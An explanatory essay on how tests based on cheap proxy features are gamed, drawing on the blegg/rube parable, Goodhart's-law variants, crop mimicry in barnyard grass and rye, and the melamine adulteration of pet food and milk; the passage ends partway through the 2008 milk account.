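# How classification by cheap features is gamed by disguised items

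## Sorting by cheap features, and what a disguise does

Classification by cheap features means judging what kind of thing something is by what is easy to observe, when the property that matters is hard to observe. For example, a shopper judges a peach by its colour, and an employer judges an applicant by a letter. This usually works, because the easy features tend to go along with the hard ones. It works less well when somebody gains from having an item put in a particular category, because features that are easy to see are often easy to change, so an item can be made to look like something it isn't. Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Biologists study another related problem, mimicry, and machine learning has the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a program misclassify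 it.

A toy case avoids the disputed facts and missing numbers of real cases because its author can stipulate everything. A good one has circulated for years.

### The factory

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*, a new factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" and one for red cubes called "rubes". The worker soon notices other differences. Bleggs are furry, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and a little translucent. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and almost no rubes do. The senior sorter mentions only in passing that bleggs contain nuggets of vanadium ore and rubes contain shreds of palladium, both of which have industrial uses. The factory has a scanner for especially puzzling objects.

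The metal is the *target property*, which the sorter cares about but cannot easily observe. Colour, shape and fur are *proxy features*, which the sorter checks because they usually go with the target property. A *test* is a rule that uses an item's proxy features to assign it to a *category*, a group whose members the sorter treats alike (here, a bin). A test is also called a *classifier*, whether a person or a machine applies it.

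The test is sometimes wrong. About 98% of objects that are blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. The share containing vanadium is slightly lower for odd specimens, at 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. The senior sorter puts purple eggs in the blegg bin, although a strict reading of the definition would exclude them because they aren't blue. She is right to do so, since their shape, fur and flexibility all point to vanadium.

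Sorting by a few features works because the features are correlated. Six features with two values each could combine in 64 ways, but nearly every object in the factory is close to one of just two combinations, so seeing some of the features is enough to predict the rest. Zack Davis, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. A camera scores each object from 0 to 7 for blueness and from 0 to 7 for "eggness", and a scanner that is expensive to run reports whether vanadium is present. A complete table of the probabilities has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. Davis replaces it with a naive Bayes model, in which each object belongs to a category and the features vary independently within each category. The model needs only 57 numbers, and the saving grows quickly as more features are added. In the model, 48% of objects are bleggs,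 48% are rubes and 4% are miscellaneous.

Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows an object with an eggness score of 7. A quarter of bleggs score 7, an eighth of miscellaneous objects do, and no rubes do. The weight on "blegg" is 0.48 × 1/4 = 0.12 and the weight on "miscellaneous" is 0.04 × 1/8 = 0.005, so the object is a blegg with probability 0.12/0.125, or 96%. The chance that the object scores 5 or more for blueness has risen from about 50% to 97.5%, even though the photograph shows no colour.

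So sorting by looks can be a reasonable choice. Let *L* be the loss from putting an object in the wrong bin, *c* the cost of a scan, and *p* the chance that looks mislead. If the scanner is reliable, a scan is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*. For an ordinary blegg *p* is 0.02, so a scan is worthwhile only if it costs less than a fiftieth of *L*.

Yudkowsky's own interest was in whether an object that looks like an ordinary blegg still counts as one when the scanner finds palladium in it. The object goes in the rube bin, so a sorter might as well say no. But palladium-bearing bleggs glow in the dark about as often as the rest, so the answer is yes for anyone who wants to predict the glow. The essay is called "Disguised Queries" because the question "is this a blegg?" stands in for another question, and which one depends on what the asker is about to do.

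### Rubes that look like bleggs

Davis had earlier written a short sequel to the parable, *Blegg Mode*, in which someone unknown has altered rubes. At a glance, the altered objects look like bleggs because they are blue, egg-shaped and furry. On closer inspection, they are hard and don't glow. Palladium is present in 90% of them, compared with 98% of rubes and 2% of ordinary bleggs.

A *disguised item* has the proxy features of a category without its target property, because something selected or altered it to pass the test. Nine in ten of Davis's altered objects fit the definition exactly. (The tenth, on the assumption that every object holds one metal or the other, contains vanadium and belongs in the blegg bin after all.)

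If 100 of 1,000 objects that look like bleggs are altered rubes, then 90 of those 100 contain palladium, as do 18 of the 900 ordinary bleggs. The chance that a blegg-looking object contains palladium therefore rises from 2% to 10.8%. In general, the chance is 2% plus 88% of the altered share, so it is 46% when half the objects are altered. Once the share passes about 55%, the sorter would do better to put everything that looks like a blegg in the rube bin.

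The error rate has risen fivefold because the mix of objects being sorted has changed, although ordinary bleggs and the worker's rule are the same as before. The worker can't detect the change by looking harder at colour, shape and fur. Someone would have to scan a random sample of, say, a hundred objects and find about eleven with palladium, where there used to be two.

*Blegg Mode* leaves the alterer's motive open, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on it, but the prices in *Unnatural Categories* suggest one. There, the factory pays its supplier $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube, and it counts them by the classifier's verdict, whatever metal they contain. A supplier who cares only about money will therefore alter rubes as long as altering each one costs less than $1. Much of what happens to a test depends on this *cost of faking*, which is what it costs for an item without the target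 property to acquire the proxy features.

Davis describes the new situation geometrically. Each object is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the points bunch together.

| | Colour | Shape | Surface | Firmness | In the dark | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bleggs | blue | egg | furry | flexible | glow | mostly vanadium |
| Rubes | red | cube | smooth | hard | no glow | mostly palladium |
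| Altered rubes | blue | egg | furry | hard | no glow | mostly palladium |

The full space used to contain two clusters and now contains three. Someone who looks only at colour, shape and surface still sees two, because altered rubes match bleggs on those three features. Davis later used this to define a mimic as something optimized to match an original in many traits but not all, so that the two form one cluster in part of the space and separate clusters in the whole.

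A feature that the alterer left unchanged, such as firmness, separates the clusters again. Neither story gives the share of ordinary bleggs that are naturally hard, so suppose it is one in fifty. Of the 900 ordinary bleggs, 18 are then hard, and one or two of those contain palladium, since Yudkowsky puts the chance that a hard blegg contains vanadium at 92%. All 100 altered objects are hard. The hard pile therefore has 118 objects, of which about 91, or 77%, contain palladium. The soft pile has 882 objects, and under 2% of them contain palladium, so the test is as accurate for soft objects as it ever was. The chance that a hard object in the sample contains vanadium has fallen from 92% before the alterations to about 23%, and a worker who kept using the old figure would badly misjudge the pile that holds all the altered objects.

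The extra feature also reduces the number of scans needed. If scans are worth their cost for doubtful objects but not for every object, the factory can scan only the 118 hard ones and skip the other 882.

Switching off the lights to see which objects glow would work equally well against the altered rubes, but it wouldn't catch the original 2%. Those are flukes, which contain the wrong metal but otherwise have the features of bleggs, including the glow. An altered rube keeps any rube features that nobody changed, so a sorter may catch it by checking one of them. This works only as long as the alterer changes nothing beyond fur and paint. If softening a rube costs five cents, hardness will stop separating altered rubes from bleggs soon after the factory starts checking it, and the sorter will need another feature that costs more to fake.

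An alterer could also put vanadium into the objects, which would then pass the test and give the factory no reason to complain. This would be *improvement*, which changes the proxy features by acquiring the target property, whereas *gaming* changes the proxy features and leaves the target property as it was. A test that checks only colour, shape and fur rewards both equally.

### Whether the worker needs a third category

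The worker in *Blegg Mode* is at first willing to count the altered objects as bleggs, out of respect for whoever went to the trouble of altering them. She can't keep this up, because what she knows about bleggs isn't true of the group once it includes the altered objects, and she wants to pick those out to send to the palladium bin. She ends up with a third mental category, though readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether she needed one.

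One of the first replies was that the whole question is idle. Let X be the properties the worker can observe and Y the ones she can't. Putting an object in bin A yields some utility U_A(X,Y), and putting it in bin B yields U_B(X,Y). She should choose A if and only if

E[U_A(X,Y) | X] > E[U_B(X,Y) | X],

that is, if A does better on average among objects that look like this one. Categories are then aids to the calculation with no deeper standing. The same commenter sketched ways of running the line. The worker might award five points for blue, ten for egg-shaped and one for furry, and sort by whether the total clears a threshold, in which case there are two categories. Or she might have a quick test for rubes, a quick test for bleggs and a scanner for whatever fails both, and by the commenter's count that makes about seven. How many categories there are depends on things like the price of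 a scan.

The formula gives the right decision for an object, but only once the worker has filled in the expectations on both sides. For that, she needs the probability that an object contains palladium given that it is blue, egg-shaped, furry and hard. If she has filed the altered objects under "blegg" and kept her old beliefs about bleggs, she will estimate 8%, when the correct probability on the figures above is 77%. Adding a third category is one way to get that number right without memorizing a table for every combination of features.

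Davis agreed that the post relied on the reader's intuition here, and offered an argument instead. Whether categories help, he argued, depends on how the objects are distributed. He imagined a belt on which colour, shape and metal still go together reasonably well, but the objects are spread far more evenly over the possible combinations, with many bluish-purple rounded cubes and reddish-purple squarish eggs. The best procedure there would be a points system with thresholds, and many objects would fall just on either side of any threshold. In Yudkowsky's factory, the objects cluster tightly with almost nothing in between, so a short description of the best procedure would naturally mention kinds of object. This seems right, and it makes the case for a third category an empirical one. If the alterer had produced partly altered objects at every stage between rube and blegg, the case would be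 much weaker.

The commenter gjm raised a different objection. If palladium is why we care, the useful category is "bleggs that contain palladium", which includes the 2% of ordinary bleggs that contain it and excludes the tenth of altered objects that don't. gjm also doubted Davis's principle of making a new category where features that are easy to observe go along with important ones that are harder to observe. Chemists separated uranium-235 from uranium-238 because the difference mattered, and they would have wanted the distinction even without an easily observed sign of it.

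Of the thousand objects from before, 108 are in gjm's category and 100 are in Davis's, with 90 in both. But the worker can't apply gjm's category without the scanner. Davis made much the same point when he replied that someone on a sorting line won't spontaneously learn to spot a kind of object that has no visible mark. He said he had been treating the 2% as flukes, and that if they weren't flukes, the worker should certainly start looking for a mark. So the choice between the two groupings depends largely on what a scan costs. Davis himself pointed out that if the factory bought a scanner cheap enough to run on everything, nobody there would have a reason to care about colour or shape again.

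Another commenter, jessicata, challenged Davis's general principle by pointing to expectation maximization, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in incomplete data. It guesses the missing features from the current clusters, refits the clusters to the guesses, and repeats. It gives features no extra weight for being easy to observe. Davis answered that he might have been on the wrong track. His verdict on the factory can still hold, though. Altered rubes differ from bleggs in firmness, glow and metal all together, so a method that ignored how easy features are to observe would presumably still find three clusters, given enough fully scanned examples.

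The parties disagreed less than the length of the exchange suggests. Davis allowed that someone who wanted the objects as living-room sculpture should count altered rubes as bleggs, since only shape and colour would matter, but should stop if the look of the room after dark mattered too. gjm observed that people with several purposes have to keep several groupings, keep one very fine grouping and merge its parts as needed, or rely less on categories. Nobody defended predicting an altered object's metal from what ordinary bleggs had contained. Davis acknowledged that the post was also an allegory about gender categories, and the inference problem does not settle the dispute over those.

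### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control or selection. "Blue eggs contain vanadium" is such a regularity, and the supplier's painted rubes break it. But proxies can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive the factory. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of failure in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) restated them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their terms, a regulator can't observe its goal G, so it keeps whatever scores above some threshold on a metric M that it can observe.

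*Regressional* Goodhart is caused by noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting items with a high M favours both high G and large positive errors. Suppose the factory wants the eggs richest in vanadium and picks the bluest ones. Suppose also that blueness equals vanadium content plus a random error, with both normally distributed on the same scale and varying equally. An egg that scores four points above average for blueness will then be, on average, only two points above average in vanadium. The bluest eggs are still the best bet, but the factory should expect less vanadium than their colour suggests and look for a proxy more closely correlated with it.

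*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later post on the same forum, argues that this effect shouldn't count as Goodhart's law. If bluer eggs are richer all the way up the scale, then blueness was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, treat the effect as the most basic of the four, the one that no choice of metric can avoid. The objection has force if the law is about measures breaking down once they are used for selection. The factory's 2% of flukes illustrate the objection, because they were on the belt before the sorting began and the sorting didn't add to them.

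*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection pushes the proxy to values where nobody has checked its relationship to the goal. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Suppose the factory has years of experience with bleggs of ordinary blueness, and the manager now sends out for the bluest objects anyone can find. Their colour might come from a different mineral. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from model insufficiency, where a single relationship holds throughout but the regulator has learned a simplified version, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The remedy for both is to choose objects that score well but whose scores are still within the familiar range.

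In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator causes the failure by acting on the proxy. As a crude example, a manager notices that blue objects contain vanadium and has the other objects painted blue. More believably, the factory installs a washing line that happens to brighten the objects, so the camera counts more bleggs but the furnace gets no more vanadium. Unlike the other forms, this one disappears if the factory only selects among objects as they come and never alters them. Before intervening, the factory can check whether changing the proxy would change the goal.

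In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link between proxy and target. Only this one of the four forms needs a disguiser. Errors, untested extremes and paint applied by the manager can each spoil a factory's sorting even when every supplier is honest. Garrabrant considered the adversarial form the main mechanism behind the law as Goodhart first stated it.

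Manheim and Garrabrant divide it further by where the agent's motive comes from. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Two dollars a blegg is the same kind of bounty, and the supplier responds by changing the paint, which the factory hadn't thought about. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own purpose from the start and exploits a metric it knows the regulator will use. For example, a supplier with a yard full of unwanted rubes might pick out the few that are naturally bluish and rounded, and ship those. The supplier hasn't altered these rubes, but they are still disguised items because it selected them for the errors in the factory's test.

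The two suppliers show why the adversarial form does not fit neatly with the others. Painting a rube repeats the manager's mistake, except that a supplier now does it on purpose, and picking out bluish rubes deliberately exploits regressional noise. *Some Comments* objects that the category is very broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. In a reply there, Manheim partly conceded the point, saying that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

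The "agent" doesn't have to intend anything, either. Davis's example is a harmless butterfly whose wings resemble those of a toxic species, so that predators leave it alone. The resemblance evolved because predators ate the butterflies that looked edible. The dependence is still one-way, as it is between supplier and factory. If the toxic species changed its markings, selection would push the harmless one to follow, but it wouldn't push the toxic species to follow a change in the harmless one.

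A disguiser, unlike noise, responds to the sorter's countermeasures, so the remedies for the other three forms are of limited use here. Garrabrant admits he has little to offer instead. His most practical suggestion is to keep the proxy secret, which he expects to work only against adversaries of limited intelligence. The factory could start squeezing the objects without telling the supplier, and for a while this would expose the hard ones. But the supplier can see which objects the factory pays $2 for and which get only $1, and after enough shipments it could work out that the price depends on firmness.

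## Weeds that came to look like rice

Barnyard grass, a common weed of rice paddies, has the same kind of disguise as the painted rubes. The factory's supplier could study the prices and work out which features to change, but a plant can't. Rice farmers produced the weed's disguise by accident, over many generations, while trying to get rid of the weed.

Farmers had good reason to remove barnyard grass, since competition from it can cut the grain yield of rice by up to 50–70%, according to Wu, Shen and colleagues in *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* (2022). The target property is whether a seedling is rice, which is hard to tell when rice and weed are both a few blades of grass. So a farmer weeding by hand checks how the plant stands and what colour its stem is, and pulls whatever looks wrong. A weed that passes for rice stays in the paddy and sets seed.

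### How weeding breeds a mimic

Suppose that one weed in 1,000 grows upright like rice and the rest sprawl. The farmer pulls 90% of the sprawling weeds but only 80% of the upright ones, which are easier to miss. Suppose every survivor leaves the same number of seeds and offspring grow the way their parents did. Upright weeds then survive at twice the rate of sprawling ones, so the ratio of upright to sprawling plants doubles each season. After ten seasons the ratio has risen about a thousandfold, so about half the weeds are upright.

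The farmer's mistakes don't have to be that lopsided. If 11% of upright weeds survive and 10% of sprawling ones do, the same change takes a little over seventy seasons, which is short in the history of a rice paddy. The mix shifts as long as the farmer spares one kind more often than the other, whereas pulling just as many weeds at random could leave it unchanged.

As upright plants take over, posture becomes a worse guide, and in the first example the share of weeds that survive weeding rises from about 10% to nearly 20%. The farmer may then start to look at stem colour, which gives an advantage to any upright weeds that happen to have green stems. The weeds don't have to notice the new check and decide to beat it, as the factory supplier did, because weeding removes the plants that fail and leaves the others to breed. A more careful weeder therefore selects for a closer resemblance to rice.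 The process depends on the available variation, so if no weed in the district has a green stem, checking for green stems will keep working.

Biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry, after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed in the 1930s that weeds had come to resemble crops by adapting to farming. The crop is the model, the weed is the mimic, and whoever or whatever tells them apart is the operator, also called the dupe.

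A sieve can do the sorting. Common vetch is a weed of lentil fields, and its seeds are normally round, but some plants have flat seeds that stay with the lentils through cleaning, so farmers sow them again the next year. In Stalin's Soviet Union, a follower of Trofim Lysenko, the crop scientist who rejected genetics, claimed that these plants were lentils that had turned into vetch. Breeding experiments refuted this in 1959. The flat-seeded plants could not be crossed with lentils. When the experimenter crossed them with round-seeded vetch, the second generation had three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the ratio expected from a single gene with a dominant round form. One mutation seems to have been enough for the disguise. The disguise of false flax, an example in *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*, involves more traits. The plant looks like cultivated flax,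 ripens at about the same time and has seeds of similar size.

### The barnyard grass genomes

Resemblance alone is weak evidence for this account, since two grasses might look alike for other reasons, and biologists long argued over Vavilov's idea. A team led from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou looked for traces of the process in the weed's DNA. They sequenced 328 accessions (seed samples kept as separate lines) from the Yangtze basin and sorted them into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups (*Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry*, 2019).

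The sorting was based on field trials. The head of the laboratory recalls in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* that the team grew over 800 accessions in an experimental paddy in 2017, each in three replicates, and treated them like rice. They repeated the trial in 2018 with about 250. Growing everything in one place matters because the shape of barnyard grass depends heavily on its surroundings. A plant collected from a paddy might stand upright only because it grew there. If it still differs from other plants given the same soil and water, the difference is probably inherited.

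Non-mimetic plants grow loosely or lie along the ground, with bent stem nodes and red or purple stem bases. Mimetic plants have straight nodes, green stem bases and compact leaves. Their side shoots (tillers) grow at a narrow angle to the main stem, so they form a tight upright clump like rice. The resemblance is strongest in seedlings.

The genomes indicate that the mimetic plants descend from the non-mimetic ones and split off about 1,000 years ago. The mimetic plants are also less genetically diverse, which suggests a bottleneck, a period when the population descended from relatively few plants. In its account, Zhejiang University treats the bottleneck as a sign of selection, but one can also occur by chance, for instance when a handful of plants colonize a new area. A chance bottleneck lowers diversity across the whole genome, whereas selection for a trait has a more concentrated effect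 around the genes responsible. The stronger evidence is therefore that particular regions of the mimetic plants' genome show signs of selection. Those regions contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's architecture, including LAZY1.

LAZY1 is a plausible candidate because it affects how far the tillers spread in rice. *A Novel Tiller Angle Gene, TAC3, together with TAC1 and D2* explains that rice plants without a working copy of the gene lose their normal response to gravity. Their tillers spread to more than 60°, and the plants sprawl much as ordinary barnyard grass does. A different change in the weed's version of the gene could have made its tillers grow more upright.

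The study therefore gives good evidence that the rice-like form is inherited and that something favoured it. It doesn't establish that LAZY1 or any other single gene among the 87 is the cause, because genes near a favoured gene tend to be inherited with it and spread too. To narrow the list, the laboratory began breeding from a mimetic and a non-mimetic parent to see which stretches of DNA go with the rice-like shape in their descendants.

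The idea that hand weeding favoured these plants is also an inference, based partly on the date. About 1,000 years ago, under the Song dynasty, China's economic centre was moving from the Yellow River to the Yangtze, the population was growing fast and rice was becoming the staple grain. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* adds that farmers there were taking up Champa rice, a quick-maturing variety that allowed two harvests a year, and that they may have weeded more intensively as a result. The timing fits, but genomes can't show why upright plants left more offspring. A tight clump might do better in a crowded paddy. The green stems are harder to explain that way, and they are what one would expect if farmers were picking out weeds by eye.

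In the United States, ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed, but the rice mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist at Washington University who worked on the study, suspects that this is because American farmers use machines, so nobody is in the field picking out weeds by eye. He offers this as speculation, and the mimic may instead have had few chances to establish itself there.

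If Olsen is right, the disguise helps the weed only where people weed by hand, and it may be a disadvantage elsewhere. Olsen lists two open questions, whether mimicry has any disadvantage for the plant and whether barnyard grass is losing its resemblance to rice now that farmers rely on herbicides. The weed has certainly responded to the herbicides. Wu and colleagues describe populations across the world that resist herbicides that work in several different ways. Some weed scientists would count this resistance as Vavilovian mimicry too, with the herbicide as the operator, since a resistant weed reacts to the chemical as a tolerant crop does.

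### Rye

Vavilov applied his idea to rye, which he thought had been a weed before it was a crop. He found the greatest variety of rye in Afghanistan, Georgia, Turkey and Iran, where it infested wheat and barley. Its Turkish name meant the plant that torments wheat and barley. Some Afghan farmers swept the rye spikes out of their fields with brooms. Others waited until the rye stood taller than the wheat, then mowed it off, and received a tax exemption for doing so.

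In the usual account, early farmers pulled the rye they could recognize, so the rye that survived looked more like wheat and barley. Harvesting then selected for plants that held on to their grain. The ears of wild rye break up when ripe and scatter their grain, but grain that stayed on the ear was harvested with the wheat and sown with it the following year. When farmers took wheat and barley into regions with colder winters and poorer soils, rye travelled with them as a contaminant. Rye grew better there than the other two, and eventually farmers were harvesting enough of it to grow it for its own sake. Botanists call a crop with this history a secondary crop.

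Weeding by eye may have kept rye in the fields, but it can't explain how rye gradually became useful, because a rye plant that looks like wheat survives weeding whether or not its grain is worth eating. The harvest was a second test, and it came much closer to selecting for what farmers wanted, which was large grains that stayed on the ear. Looking like wheat wasn't enough to pass this test, so rye could pass it only by becoming a better crop.

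Later work supports the weed origin fairly well. *Sequencing of historical plastid genomes reveal exceptional genetic diversity* finds ample evidence that domesticated rye came from weedy rye and not directly from wild plants. Rye from the earliest farming sites always appears with wheat or barley, and the domesticated form first appears in the seventh millennium BC, mixed into stores of two early wheats in Anatolia and Syria. *Genetic diversity and relationship between domesticated rye and its wild relatives* reports that substantial amounts of rye grain appear only in Bronze Age Europe, long after farmers had domesticated wheat and barley, which is about what Vavilov's account would predict.

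*The introduction and spread of rye (Secale cereale) in the Iberian Peninsula* describes several separate domestications of rye. It also notes that without chaff, archaeologists struggle to tell wild rye from cultivated rye, or even from wild einkorn wheat, so it is often unclear whether an early find was a crop or a weed.

The evidence that rye mimicked wheat is much weaker than the evidence that it began as a weed. Archaeologists recover grains and bits of chaff, which can't show whether a rye seedling 8,000 years ago looked like wheat. Vavilov's Afghan farmers evidently recognized ripe rye easily. It is plausible that young rye plants came to look like wheat, as barnyard grass came to look like rice, but nobody has genetic evidence for this comparable to the Yangtze genomes.

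Although nobody set out to breed a better weed, people probably did try to improve some of these plants once they were growing them as crops. In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) used measurements of ancient seeds to estimate how fast various crops changed under domestication. Rye and kodo millet, which both began as field weeds, changed faster than plants such as squash that people first domesticated from the clearings and rubbish heaps around their camps. This is probably because the people who took up rye were already farmers and chose seed deliberately.

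Barnyard grass has also become a crop. One form is a millet grown in the cool, dry parts of East Asia where rice grows badly. Wu and colleagues estimate that it was domesticated about 5,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before the Yangtze mimics split off, so their mimicry played no part in its domestication.

### Weeding by camera

Farmers are now using cameras on sprayers or drones to photograph their fields. A program identifies the weeds in the images, and the machine sprays only those. *Weed detection to weed recognition* points out that this lets farmers use treatments in a growing crop that would otherwise kill it, such as heat or a herbicide that harms every plant. The result then depends on how well the program tells weeds from the crop, which it typically does by leaf shape, colour and texture, as a human weeder would.

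Weed scientist Guy Coleman and his colleagues have asked in a journal paper whether weed-detection programs could select for crop mimicry. Coleman discusses the idea in *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from GROW, a group that promotes integrated weed management. Hand weeding led barnyard grass to resemble rice, and he asks, "If that selection led to mimicry, why shouldn't algorithms?" He expects camera-based weeding to cover far larger areas, and to happen more often, than that hand weeding did.

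Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, is more hopeful about the machines. They don't get tired, bored or hot, so they make fewer errors than people. They can also use infrared or multispectral sensors to detect differences that human weeders can't see.

Fewer errors alone would not prevent mimicry. Human weeders differ from one another and change what they look for, whereas one program running on thousands of sprayers misses the same kind of plant in every field, so a weed of that kind has an advantage in all of them. Extra sensors should help for longer, because they can measure features such as infrared reflectance, which, like firmness in the factory, the disguise does not yet include. But once sprayers use reflectance to choose which plants to kill, selection will act on it too. How long it stays useful will depend on how much the weeds vary in it and how much changing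 it harms them.

Coleman's team tested the idea in a greenhouse, using a program trained to classify plants as either wheat or annual ryegrass. They selected ryegrass plants that resembled wheat and crossed them. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, Coleman reports that the plants' form shifted towards wheat within two generations, with a heritability of 0.43. By the standard formula, if the selected parents score ten points above their generation's average for resemblance to wheat, their offspring will score about four points above that average.

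This shows that ryegrass has the inherited variation that mimicry would need. It is weaker evidence of how fast mimicry would evolve on a farm. A sprayer there also misses weeds because a leaf hides them or the light is bad, and those survivors pass on no trait that helps their offspring evade the sprayer. Coleman advises farmers never to rely on one method. He also warns that if the same algorithm directs both the herbicide and the tillage, a weed that it mistakes for wheat escapes both.

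As of October 2026, reports of weeds evolving to evade cameras in commercial fields are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because the machines are new and weed scientists study herbicide resistance far more than other adaptations. A test for such evolution would be to collect seed from weeds that survived several seasons of camera-guided spraying, grow it beside seed from fields without cameras, and compare how often the program misses each group.

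## Melamine in milk and the nitrogen test for protein

Unlike barnyard grass's resemblance to rice, the disguise in China's 2008 milk scandal was deliberate. People made a product to disguise watered-down milk and sold it by the tonne. Its active ingredient was melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and resins. Melamine made the diluted milk appear to have as much protein as ordinary milk because the usual protein test measures nitrogen, which melamine also contains.

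### From nitrogen to protein

A dairy that pays for milk by weight alone also pays for any water the supplier has added. Water dilutes the protein, which accounts for much of milk's value. So a dairy can make watering unprofitable by paying for protein content or rejecting milk with too little protein. But the supplier then profits from a high protein reading, whether or not the protein is there.

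Milk contains many different proteins, mixed with fat, sugar and minerals, and measuring them directly is laborious. Measuring nitrogen is easier, and almost all the nitrogen in milk is in its protein. Laboratories do this in two main ways, and *Comparative study of the most commonly used methods for total protein determination* applies both to milk. In the Kjeldahl method, a technician heats the sample with sulfuric acid at 420°C, which turns its nitrogen into ammonium, then distils and titrates the ammonium to measure it. In the Dumas method, a machine burns the sample in oxygen at 1,100°C, converts the nitrogen to gas and measures the gas by how well it conducts heat. Dumas takes three or four minutes and Kjeldahl several hours, according to *Methods for Testing the Quality Attributes of Plant-Based Foods*. Both methods measure the total nitrogen in the sample, whatever molecules it came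 from.

The laboratory then multiplies by a fixed factor. For food in general the traditional factor is 6.25, which assumes that protein is 16% nitrogen and that all the nitrogen in the food belongs to protein. *Protein Determination* describes both assumptions as quite rough. For milk the factor is 6.38, equivalent to protein that is 15.7% nitrogen:

protein = 6.38 × total nitrogen.

The error is small in unadulterated milk. Milk naturally contains 180 to 400 parts per million of urea, according to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*, and urea makes up about 55% of the compounds that contain nitrogen but aren't protein. If urea also holds about 55% of the nitrogen in those compounds, they add one or two grams to the protein reading for a kilogram of milk. A buyer can allow for this because all milk contains these compounds.

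Melamine is 67% nitrogen by mass, according to the International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010). The test multiplies the mass of nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate milk protein, so it counts one gram of melamine as a little over four grams of protein.

Suppose a kilogram of milk contains 32 grams of protein, and therefore 5 grams of nitrogen. A supplier replaces a tenth of the milk with water, which leaves 28.8 grams of protein and 4.5 grams of nitrogen. Adding 0.75 grams of melamine puts back the missing 0.5 grams of nitrogen, and the protein reading returns to 32 grams.

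The nitrogen measurement is correct, because the diluted milk does contain 5 grams of nitrogen. The error comes from multiplying all of it by 6.38, a factor that applies only to nitrogen in milk protein, so a more precise instrument would not fix it. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since the link between nitrogen and protein held well enough until suppliers had a reason to break it.

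### Pet food in 2007

Melamine had already caused an outbreak of kidney failure in South Korean pets in 2004. The American outbreak of 2007 began with wheat gluten, a protein extract that manufacturers use to thicken the gravy in pet food. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2008), ChemNutra, an importer in Nevada, ordered gluten from one company, which ordered it from another. The product was really wheat flour with melamine in it, an FDA official explained in the American Animal Hospital Association's report *Tainted Wheat Flour* (2007).

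ChemNutra imported more than 800 tonnes in at least 13 shipments, invoiced at nearly $850,000. The product was labeled as at least 75% protein. Flour contains far less, but each 1% of melamine in the mixture raises the measured protein content by about four percentage points.

Before any laboratory found the problem, pet owners complained to Menu Foods, a Canadian manufacturer, that cats and dogs were suffering kidney failure. Nine cats then died in the company's taste trials, and it announced a recall on March 16, 2007. The FDA's forensic chemists found melamine and related compounds in both the pet food and the gluten, according to the agency's annual enforcement report, *Center for Veterinary Medicine*. Nobody keeps a national count of pet deaths, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri cites consumer reports to the FDA suggesting that about 1,950 cats and 2,200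 dogs died (*Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food*, 2009).

ChemNutra and its two owners pleaded guilty in June 2009 to selling adulterated and misbranded food. In February 2010, a court gave the owners three years' probation and fined them $5,000 each. It fined the company $25,000. The court ordered no further restitution because a related civil suit had produced a $24 million settlement, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency.

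The FDA began sampling all wheat gluten from China, and then all rice protein concentrate after melamine turned up in that too. In April 2007 it issued an import alert that covered every vegetable protein product from China but didn't cover milk. Inspectors could refuse a shipment unless the importer had evidence that it was free of melamine.

### Infant formula in 2008

That same year, Zhang Yujun, a cattle farmer in Hebei province, began mixing melamine with malt starch and selling the result as "protein powder". SHINE, the website of the *Shanghai Daily*, dates his production from October 2007, while *Two executed in China over tainted milk scandal* (2009), a Xinhua report in China Daily, gives July. Both dates fall after the American recall had shown publicly how melamine affects a protein test. He made more than 770 tonnes and sold more than 600, some of it through dealers.

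The melamine entered the milk at collecting stations, between the farm and the factory. In *The Melamine Incident*, an account by World Health Organization (WHO) staff, Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) report that people at the stations added it to raw milk that had already been diluted. One supplier, Geng Jinping, sold over 900 tonnes of milk containing 434 kilograms of protein powder to the Sanlu Group, which had been China's leading seller of milk powder for 15 years.

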